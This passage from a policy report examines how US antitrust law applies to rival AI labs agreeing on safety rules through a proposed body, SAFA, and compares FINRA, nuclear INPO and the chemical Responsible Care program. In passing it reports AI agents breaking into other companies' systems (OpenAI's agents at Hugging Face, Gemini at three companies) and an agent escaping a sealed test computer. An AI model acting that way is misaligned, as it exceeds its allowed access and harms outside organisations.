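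The White House accord partly shares this difficulty. It calls for companies to monitor their models during deployment, which is hard to do for a model that runs on other people's computers. It also requires an outside auditor and an independent board committee, both of which have fixed costs. The six signatories can easily afford them. If Congress later made the four steps law for every developer, a possibility mentioned in the accord, these costs would be a heavier burden for small companies, which is the same objection critics now raise to common standards.

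## Whether rivals may lawfully agree on safety rules

A company can set its own safety rules, but competitors that write rules together have to comply with antitrust law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can probably lawfully agree on how to test a model. An agreement on how fast to improve their models would be much harder to defend, even if safety were their only motive.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

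The main US law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Read literally, this would ban most ordinary contracts, because a factory that promises its output to one buyer can no longer sell it to another. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has therefore applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff first has to prove that separate companies made an agreement. The agreement doesn't have to be written down, but similar behavior alone doesn't prove one. If Google delays a model because it saw Anthropic delay one, and the two companies had no agreement, neither has broken Section 1.

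The plaintiff must also show that the agreement was unreasonable. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without measuring the harm or considering justifications. Courts reserve this treatment for conduct that long experience has shown to be almost always harmful.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. It usually works in three steps:

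1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

Plaintiffs lose most of these cases at the first step, often because the companies are too small to affect the market. That defense would be less convincing from three of the leading AI developers.

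A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit can collect three times the damages plus legal fees, all of it from any one of the defendants. The Justice Department can also prosecute violations as crimes, though it normally does so only for blatant cartels. Company lawyers therefore tend to be cautious even about cooperation that is probably legal.

### Why safety is a weak defense

The Supreme Court considered a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would push engineers to do cheap, careless work and that buildings and bridges would become dangerous.

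The Court rejected the argument without deciding whether bidding was dangerous. It held that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad," because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

This is awkward for the labs because their main argument for common rules resembles the engineers' argument. The labs say that competition pushes each of them to release models too early. An antitrust lawyer could read the earlier two-lab game as a description of why companies form cartels.

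The labs would do better to argue that a common test improves competition. A hospital choosing between two models can't easily tell which is safer. If both developers publish results from the same test, the hospital can compare the models, and the developers have a reason to compete on safety. A court can count that benefit under the rule of reason.

Benefits to people outside the market for AI models are harder to count in the agreement's favor. Hugging Face was not buying a model from OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so rules that prevent such intrusions would mostly protect outsiders. A court that followed the engineers' case strictly would give this benefit little weight, although it is one of the best reasons for common rules.

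Some courts have been more flexible. In 1993 a federal appeals court ordered a fuller hearing on MIT's agreement with other universities about financial aid, partly because the agreement might have made college accessible to more students. But in 2021, when the National Collegiate Athletic Association defended its limits on benefits for athletes, the Supreme Court told it that a request for special treatment belonged in Congress.

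### When companies capture a standard

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a private safety standard that many state and local governments copy into law. A maker of plastic pipe for electrical wiring wanted its product, which competed with steel pipe, approved under the code.

Allied Tube, the largest US producer of the steel pipe, worked with other steel companies to block the proposal. They recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, and paid more than $100,000 in expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

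Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result. By the same reasoning, the AI labs could not treat SAFA's meetings as protected lobbying just because they hoped Congress would one day adopt SAFA's standards.

The Court didn't object to private safety standards in general. It said they could help competition if they rested on objective expert judgment and if the procedures kept interested companies from biasing the result. SAFA could follow this advice by giving independent experts a majority of the votes and publishing its reasons. A rule that only SAFA's founders could easily meet would carry much more legal risk if no open-weight developer had taken part in writing it.

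SAFA itself could also be liable. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards society liable after volunteers on one of its committees used its name to suggest that a company's boiler part was unsafe. One of the volunteers worked for a competitor that benefited. The society was liable even though its leaders had not approved the scheme. SAFA would face a similar risk if it relied on technical staff borrowed from the labs.

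### Four agreements, from low risk to high

Nobody appears to have asked a court to rule on any of these agreements involving frontier AI, except through disputed claims in one recent lawsuit. The ratings below are therefore estimates based on older cases.

| What the labs agree to do | Likely legal test | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Rule of reason | Low |
| Adopt a common voluntary test | Rule of reason | Low if the process is fair |
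| Refuse to release models that fail it | Probably rule of reason, possibly per se | High |
| Slow development | Possibly per se | Very high |

#### Sharing test methods

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. If OpenAI told Anthropic how an agent had escaped from a sealed test computer, and Anthropic fixed the same weakness, both companies would have safer tests, and neither would have promised to sell less or charge more.

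The legal risk rises if the labs also exchange business plans. If OpenAI told Anthropic that its next model was weak at programming and would not be ready until June, Anthropic could delay its own without risk of falling behind. SAFA could avoid this by having its own staff collect results from unreleased models and by giving the labs only what they need to improve their tests.

#### Adopting a common voluntary test

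Under this kind of agreement, the labs all run the same test but can still release a model that does badly. Customers get a fair comparison without losing any products. The main danger is a captured standard, as in *Allied Tube*. The founders could choose a test that makes their own models look safe and a competitor's look dangerous.

#### Refusing to release models that fail

This agreement would keep products off the market, so a court would examine it much more closely. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists said insurers would misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for necessary care. The Court applied the rule of reason but rejected that justification, citing the engineers' case.

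The labs would face greater legal risk if they also acted against outsiders. In a 1961 case, gas companies allegedly refused to supply gas to customers using a burner that their trade association had not approved. The Court allowed the burner's manufacturer to sue on the theory that this was illegal per se. Google would take a similar risk if, by agreement with other SAFA members, it refused to rent cloud computers to any developer without SAFA's approval.

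A lab can avoid most of the legal risk by deciding alone when to hold back a model. SAFA could publish a model's score, and each lab could announce what score would stop a release. But a public promise to hold back a model only if rivals do the same looks more like an offer to make an agreement.

This is a problem for SAFA's design, because cartels use the same kinds of monitoring and penalties that would make its members keep their commitments. A court could still accept them in a good testing scheme, but it would want to know exactly what the members had promised one another.

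#### Slowing development

An agreement to improve models more slowly resembles an agreement to limit output, except that it limits quality instead of quantity. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, claiming they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled that year without admitting they had broken the law.

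The European Commission brought a similar case against German carmakers, and in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. The companies had the technology to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required but had agreed not to compete on this. The Commission also told them which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including agreeing on a standard design for the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid.

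The AI labs have a much better motive than the carmakers, who were holding back a technology that protected the public. A US court might also hesitate to apply the per se rule to an agreement as unusual as an AI slowdown. But under the rule of reason the labs would still need to show that the agreement helps competition, and the 1978 decision rules out the argument that competition itself is too dangerous.

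A rule about testing can also limit the pace of development. A two-week safety test barely slows a lab that can keep working on its next model in the meantime. But suppose a lab releases a model every 60 days, and a new rule allows it to submit only one model at a time for a 90-day test. The lab could then release about four models a year instead of six. A court would probably ask why the test needed 90 days and whether the members had chosen that length to slow one another down.

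SAFA's reported functions mostly concern testing, reporting and audits. Amodei's proposal for limits on AI progress and Hassabis's suggestion that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown would carry far more legal risk.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing on pace. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

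The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. They object only to the collective decision. They say each company could lawfully slow down alone, and that the companies may also ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The plaintiffs want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

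#### The evidence of an agreement

The complaint relies on press reports and public statements, and contains no leaked emails or minutes of secret meetings. According to Stan, it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." The plaintiffs say Amodei made the offer in his September 12 essay, the other companies' leaders accepted it, and Lehane confirmed the cooperation three days later.

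The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from AI company employees, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the plan was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. If courts accepted that reasoning too readily, executives would learn not to ask in public whether a safety plan was legal.

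This account is weakest where it connects slowing development with setting standards. Amodei wrote about slowing development, but Lehane confirmed work on a standards body. Showing that three labs discussed tests would not prove that four labs agreed to improve their models more slowly. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks especially thin, because Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but his company was not part of the reported talks on standards.

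The companies can also argue that their leaders reached similar conclusions independently, or that they were asking the government to act, which is generally protected. But in his essay, Amodei also asked other labs to coordinate, and several of their leaders publicly agreed with him, so the plaintiffs can cite more than the timing.

#### The claimed harm

Subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. They sued six days after Amodei's essay, which was hardly enough time for a slowdown to affect a product. To measure any loss, they would have to compare today's models with the better ones that might have existed without an agreement.

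Still, even a small loss per customer could be expensive for the companies. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less to each of 10 million people for six months. The damages would be $60 million, and the companies would owe triple that, $180 million. The plaintiffs could also win an order against the agreement by proving only that it threatened to harm them.

No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and the accusations remain unproven. A dismissal would not necessarily settle whether SAFA is lawful, because the suit is mainly about pace.

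### The 2004 law on standards bodies

Congress has already given some standards organizations limited protection. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended an older law on joint research, and the combined rules are in sections 4301 to 4306 of Title 15 of the US Code.

To qualify, an organization must develop voluntary standards by consensus, and its procedures must provide:

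- openness to interested parties
- a balance of interests
- due process
- a way to appeal

A qualifying body gets two main benefits. A court must judge its standards work under the rule of reason, even if the conduct might otherwise be illegal per se. And if the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. The protection covers writing standards and using them to assess products, but not fixing prices or dividing up markets.

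The companies that take part don't share this protection, because the law excludes participants from its definition of a "standards development organization" and leaves their liability unchanged if they stand to benefit from the standard. If a captured SAFA standard caused $50 million of damage, SAFA might owe $50 million, but OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could owe $150 million.

SAFA, as described in September, also seems unlikely to qualify. Three companies that wrote the first rules without their competitors would struggle to show openness or a balance of interests. SAFA could improve its chances by admitting open-weight developers, customers and independent researchers from the start and letting them appeal. This would probably slow its work, which its founders may not want.

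The older part of the law, which covers companies that carry out joint research, offers the labs more. They could set up a venture to develop better tests and, by notifying the agencies, limit their own liability to actual damages. But the law excludes most agreements that restrict what members sell or what other research they do, so it would not cover a promise to withhold a model or slow down training.

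In a comment on new guidance, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, asked the federal agencies to go further and presume that genuine joint ventures in AI research help competition, as long as they are reasonably limited to activities such as research, testing and validation. The request matters because in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

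### Getting the government's opinion in advance

Companies unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe the plan and supply supporting documents. The department may then say whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and it publishes its answer.

In 2000, the Justice Department reviewed a proposal from the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit research group for the electricity industry. Energy companies would share information about weaknesses in their computer security but not about prices or other competitive matters. The department said it did not intend to challenge the program. A plan for AI labs to report security incidents to one another could be quite similar.

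A Justice Department business review letter covers only future conduct, so the three companies would be wise to request one before SAFA starts work. The letter also depends on the companies giving the department accurate information, and the department can change its position later. Most importantly, a letter doesn't stop state officials or private plaintiffs from suing. The FTC can give similar advisory opinions with similar limits. No request concerning SAFA appears to be public.

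Informal encouragement, such as the White House's reported instruction to agree on standards within the industry first, gives companies much less legal protection. In a 1940 case, oil companies accused of fixing prices said that federal officials had known about their scheme. The Supreme Court replied that the companies would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" it.

#### Formal supervision

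FINRA has a stronger defense against antitrust claims than SAFA would, because the Securities and Exchange Commission can approve or reject FINRA's rules. Courts have held that federal securities law can displace antitrust law where the commission actively supervises the conduct. The original proposal for a FINRA-style body might have offered some antitrust protection, depending on how Congress wrote the law. The September plan dropped government oversight, which was the best reason to expect that protection.

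Another existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, could allow closer coordination. Under it, the president can find that national defense is under threat and invite companies to make a voluntary agreement. If the attorney general approves the agreement and the companies follow its rules, they have a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. The procedure could arguably cover AI models that threaten national security, but officials would have to supervise the work, and nobody has reported a plan to use it this way.

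In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that labs already have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the dispute over a waiver. He is a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, a firm that advises large companies.

### What the antitrust agencies have done

The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce federal antitrust law. By early December, neither appeared to have announced a case against the labs over safety cooperation.

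The Justice Department gave a general warning months before Amodei's essay. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but also wanted to make sure that companies followed the rules on sharing information and collaborating. No Justice Department investigation of SAFA or the alleged slowdown is publicly documented, but one could exist, because the department often keeps investigations confidential.

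On September 15, the day OpenAI confirmed its work on a standards body, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His remark was about exemptions, so it doesn't mean he considers every shared test illegal.

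The FTC also had an inquiry under way into AI's risks to consumers, which the press reported on September 30. It was not an antitrust investigation of the three companies' plan. Ferguson's place on the White House's AI task force may give him more influence over any future exemption.

In October, Law360 ran the headline "Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'". Moat-digging means building an advantage that keeps competitors out. Law360 also reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown. The "narrow waiver" in Amodei's essay might cover much less.

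### The debate over an exemption

Antitrust agencies can decide not to sue the labs over a private agreement to slow down, but they generally cannot prevent subscribers from suing. If the labs want full protection, they will probably need Congress to pass an antitrust exemption, which shields specified cooperation between competitors from competition law.

Earlier in 2026, some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December. Supporters of a provision often try to attach it to a defense bill because one passes almost every year.

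Other legislators opposed an exemption. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to work together. Hawley distrusts the technology as well as the companies, and he also wants mandatory federal testing of advanced AI.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request "a ruse" and propose another way to organize safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. The accusation is hard to prove, since an executive could sincerely fear a lawsuit and also welcome a rule that helped the company. But a badly written exemption would be dangerous whatever the executives' motives, because it could protect talks about prices, release dates or how to treat a new competitor.

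#### Why many experts preferred guidance

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether labs that coordinated a slowdown for safety should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber did not name the experts it quoted, so their answers are more useful for their arguments than as a poll of the profession.

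One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but wanted the agencies to answer requests for review letters promptly. The same expert said industries had long used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. Another doubted that today's agencies would do the job well, but still preferred them to Congress, which might write a single rule that suited nobody.

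A third expert, relying on the engineers' case, argued that if agencies start accepting safety as a reason to suppress competition, they might next have to consider any other popular social goal. This expert also preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily as technology develops.

At least one respondent thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a "slippery slope." Another opposed an exemption, arguing that the government should regulate frontier AI in advance because developers had shown they lacked the incentives to make it safe.

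Guidance would probably be enough for most of what SAFA is reported to be planning. The agencies could explain how labs may share incident reports and test methods, what procedures a fair standard needs, and which subjects members must never discuss. This would reassure cautious lawyers without protecting a cartel. It would not help much with an agreement to slow AI development, because guidance cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful.

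#### What a narrow exemption could cover

Congress has written limited exemptions before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats for security purposes, but it explicitly did not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets. Congress originally set the law to expire after ten years.

A similar law for frontier AI could protect the exchange of incident reports and methods for sealing off tests. It could require a government official to attend the meetings and the companies to publish their minutes, with sensitive details removed. An expiry date would force Congress to check whether the companies had used the exemption as intended.

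An exemption for agreements on pace would be much harder to limit, since the harmful conduct and the protected conduct would be nearly the same. Three labs could slow down to allow time for safety research, but they could also use the delay to protect their profits or save money on training. A public agency would at least have to decide how long the slowdown lasted and whether a smaller competitor could catch up.

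Congress could avoid the problem by ordering the delay itself. If it passed a law with a waiting period like the one Amodei outlined in November, each lab could obey without making any agreement with its rivals.

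## Whether industries have policed themselves well

Without a new law behind it, SAFA would depend on companies being willing to police themselves. Other industries have tried this, with very different results. Useful points of comparison are who has to join, who approves the rules, who inspects the members, how breaches are punished and how safety changed afterward.

### FINRA and the brokerage firms

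Hassabis and the Trump administration both had FINRA in mind as a model. FINRA is a private nonprofit, but it gets most of its power from a federal law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Congress amended the act in 1938 to let brokerage firms form associations that register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress later made membership compulsory, and nearly all firms that trade securities now have to join FINRA, according to the law firm Miller Shah.

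FINRA writes its own rules, but it has to file them with the SEC, which normally publishes a proposed rule for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties. If SAFA worked this way, rival labs and independent researchers could publicly criticize a lenient threshold on a hacking test before a government agency decided whether to approve it.

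FINRA's examiners inspect its member firms. When they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, or make it repay customers. It can also bar individuals from the industry. According to its *Key Statistics*, FINRA expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 people between 2020 and 2024. It barred 182 people in 2024, or roughly one for every 3,500 registered representatives, based on the 2025 total of 639,723 (FINRA, 2026).

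The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counts FINRA's cases separately, using a different method. It found that FINRA reported 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before. Fines rose from $59 million to $75 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Total penalties, including repayments to customers and profits firms had to give up, reached $154 million.

These totals can mislead. One very large fine accounted for the increase, and without it fines would have fallen by 15%, according to PLANADVISER's *FINRA Had Fewer Cases, More Settlement Money in 2025*. That implies the fine was about $25 million. Customers got back about $15 million, down from $23 million in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

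A falling number of cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is catching fewer of those who break the rules. The figures show that FINRA punishes its members, which is more than many industry bodies do, but they do not show how much fraud it prevents. FINRA and the SEC both had authority over Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm, and neither uncovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008.

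#### The fight over expelling Alpine Securities

In 2022 FINRA sanctioned the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, which it accused of charging customers unreasonable fees, and ordered it to stop breaking the rules. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional. FINRA then concluded that Alpine had violated the order and used a fast procedure to expel it. Under that procedure, an expulsion took effect before the SEC could review it, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

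On November 22, 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case. The three judges disagreed about FINRA's wider authority but agreed on this limit, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that this left FINRA's structure intact but did not rule out later challenges.

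In April 2026, federal district judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private entity, so the president doesn't have to appoint its officers, according to AltsWire's *Court dismisses Alpine's constitutional challenge to FINRA authority*. She also ruled that Alpine would have to go directly to an appeals court to argue that it had a right to a jury trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine planned to appeal.

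Expulsion from FINRA can put a firm out of business, which makes it a strong penalty and is also why the appeals court wanted a government agency to review an expulsion before it took effect. SAFA would probably avoid this constitutional problem at the start, because a lab it expelled could keep selling its models. If Congress later required SAFA's approval to sell a model, as Hassabis proposed for his version, an expelled lab could bring much the same case as Alpine.

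As reported in September, SAFA would lack FINRA's legal backing and government oversight. No law would require a lab to join, no agency would approve SAFA's rules or hear appeals, and an expelled lab could still legally do business. FINRA's bylaws also give members of the public more board seats than the industry, and nobody has reported a similar promise for SAFA.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

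The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a more encouraging precedent for SAFA's founders, because the industry runs it and no law requires companies to join. US utilities created it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared another accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

Every company with a license to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and an operating budget of about $110 million, mainly from members' dues, according to its chapter in the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its board consists of its chief executive and the heads of member companies, so it is formally less independent than FINRA.

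#### How an inspection works

Each plant gets a major visit about every two years. For the largest reviews, a team of 18 to 25 people examines everything from maintenance and radiation protection to how managers behave. Some members are permanent INPO staff, while others work at competing or neighboring utilities and join for a single visit or on a loan of 18 to 24 months. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

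The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies, compares the plant with INPO's standards and reports to the utility's chief executive. It also scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO has traditionally revealed every plant's score to all the chief executives in a private room at their annual conference, where the head of a badly rated plant had to explain what had gone wrong. That would be harder for a chief executive to ignore than a written report.

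INPO's incident reporting is more demanding than anything reported for SAFA. Members must report the most urgent events within six business days of discovering them. INPO analyzes the reports and can issue recommendations that every member must act on, and its inspectors later check whether each plant has done so.

#### The insurer and the regulator

INPO keeps its scores and reports secret from the public, as the White House accord does with AI companies' audits. But the plants' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees INPO's evaluations and uses them to judge risk. A plant with a bad score can pay a higher premium. A utility can legally leave INPO, but leaving would be expensive because it would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight.

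The NRC can also shut a plant down. When INPO finds a violation that federal rules require a utility to report, it tells the utility, and makes sure the NRC learns of the violation if the utility doesn't report it. INPO can suspend a member that won't cooperate, though it usually talks to the company's chief executive or board first.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including operators asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. INPO then convened an industry panel, which condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and this criticism helped force out several top executives.

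#### How much safer INPO made the plants

Since the 1980s, emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants have become much rarer, workers have received less radiation, and the median plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output. The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since INPO began. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

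It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell point out that the accident also led the NRC to inspect plants more often and demand more detailed reports, and that the NRC kept several plants closed for years in the late 1980s. The industry's own trade group, NEI, credits the NRC, INPO and the utilities' safety culture, among other factors, in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Every utility joined INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it to use as a comparison.

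INPO and the NRC also failed to catch serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in time. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining.

It is unclear whether INPO can keep its influence as new companies enter the industry. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. An INPO executive acknowledged that the organization had developed around large conventional reactors. SAFA could have similar trouble recruiting AI startups, which would bear its costs before they saw any benefit.

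The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has defended the plan by saying that the industry's own safety culture is strong. That may be true, but the culture developed under a regulator that inspected often and could close a plant. If INPO works well partly because of the NRC, its success is a poor reason to weaken the NRC.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Of the four precedents, Responsible Care offers the best evidence, because researchers could compare companies that joined with companies that didn't. The US chemical industry adopted the program in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

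The industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required all its members to take part and follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. For example, a company had to have a program for reducing pollution, but it could choose its own target. Each company graded its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the grade.

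The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by 2000. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law was part of the reason, and it would worry SAFA's lawyers too.

#### What King and Lenox compared

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good ideas would make members pollute less even without penalties, or whether companies would join for the good publicity and then do little.

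The data came from a federal database in which factories report how much of each toxic chemical they release. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of those companies belonged to the program in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. Members were larger than average and owned about a third of the facilities.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so a simple total of pounds released would have been misleading. King and Lenox instead weighted each chemical according to the smallest spill that companies had to report to the government. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit.

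King and Lenox then estimated how much pollution to expect from each facility, given its size, its part of the industry and the year, and subtracted that from what it actually released. If a paint factory with 200 workers would normally release 1,000 weighted pounds but released 1,300, it was dirtier than expected, even if it looked clean next to a large pesticide plant. They averaged the results for all of a company's facilities to see how it compared with its competitors and whether it was catching up.

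#### What they found

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. This makes sense if joining offered some protection against critics and lawsuits, since those companies needed it most.

Members also improved no faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left during the period, which made an effect hard to detect with that method. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the program failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

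The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. After 1990, progress sped up mainly among companies outside the program, perhaps because the program drew public attention to them. Without a comparison group, the association could have presented the industry-wide cut as proof that the program worked.

King and Lenox cautioned that their models explained only a small part of the variation in companies' progress. They also noted that members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier, or may have improved in ways the database didn't cover, such as avoiding accidents.

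#### Later studies

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used more years of data, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because companies chose whether to join, they also tried to correct for differences between members and non-members, using factors that should influence membership but not pollution directly. They estimated that the program raised the pollution intensity of members' plants by 15.1%, while pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year. As they note, this is a warning about programs that lack outside certification.

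In separate work, however, the same two economists found that membership in the program reduced accidents. Companies may have put more effort into the codes that protected their own property, since an accident can destroy a factory, while ordinary pollution mostly harms the neighbors. AI labs could similarly take more care to prevent the theft of a model than to prevent harm to strangers.

Researchers disagree sharply over whether voluntary pollution programs work, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). But the favorable studies they cite examined a program run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, so they are weaker evidence for an industry body acting alone.

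The chemical companies responded to criticism. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the program required every participant to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Both pollution studies end before that change, so they provide little evidence of how well the stricter version works.

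### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry has had its own body since July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies promised to focus over the following year on identifying best practices, supporting safety research and setting up secure ways to share information about risks. They also planned a public library of tests for frontier models, an advisory board and a charter.

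The forum has grown and produced some useful work. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so it already includes a company that SAFA was not expected to cover at first. The forum has supported a research fund and published papers on evaluations and on companies' own safety frameworks. In 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities.

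That agreement partly overlaps with SAFA's planned rules on incidents. But the sharing happens in private, so outsiders can't tell whether Google used the agreement to warn the other labs after Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026. A rule requiring members to publish at least the date and type of each incident would let people judge whether the sharing was working.

The founding announcement gave the forum no inspectors and no penalties. Members had to "demonstrate strong commitment to frontier model safety," but the announcement did not say how they should demonstrate it or what would happen if they stopped. It also defined frontier models as only those more capable than the most advanced existing models, which, taken literally, would have excluded every model the founders had released.

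The forum is evidence that competing labs can cooperate on research and share information when doing so costs them little. The research fund was worth less than a tenth of what INPO spends in a year. The forum's founders never said it would regulate anyone, so it would be unfair to call it a failed regulator.

### How well AI companies have kept their promises

Researchers have also tried to measure whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments. The best test so far covers promises that companies began making to the Biden White House in July 2023, on matters such as outside testing, protecting models from theft and reporting what their systems can do.

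*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored what 16 companies had disclosed against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI got the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average was a little over 50%. The companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights from theft, where eleven scored zero.

The scores measure whether the public could confirm that a company kept its promises. The public could not confirm many of them. The researchers could score only public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to publish the details of its security, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Apple also signed a year after the first companies and was not a leading developer of frontier models.

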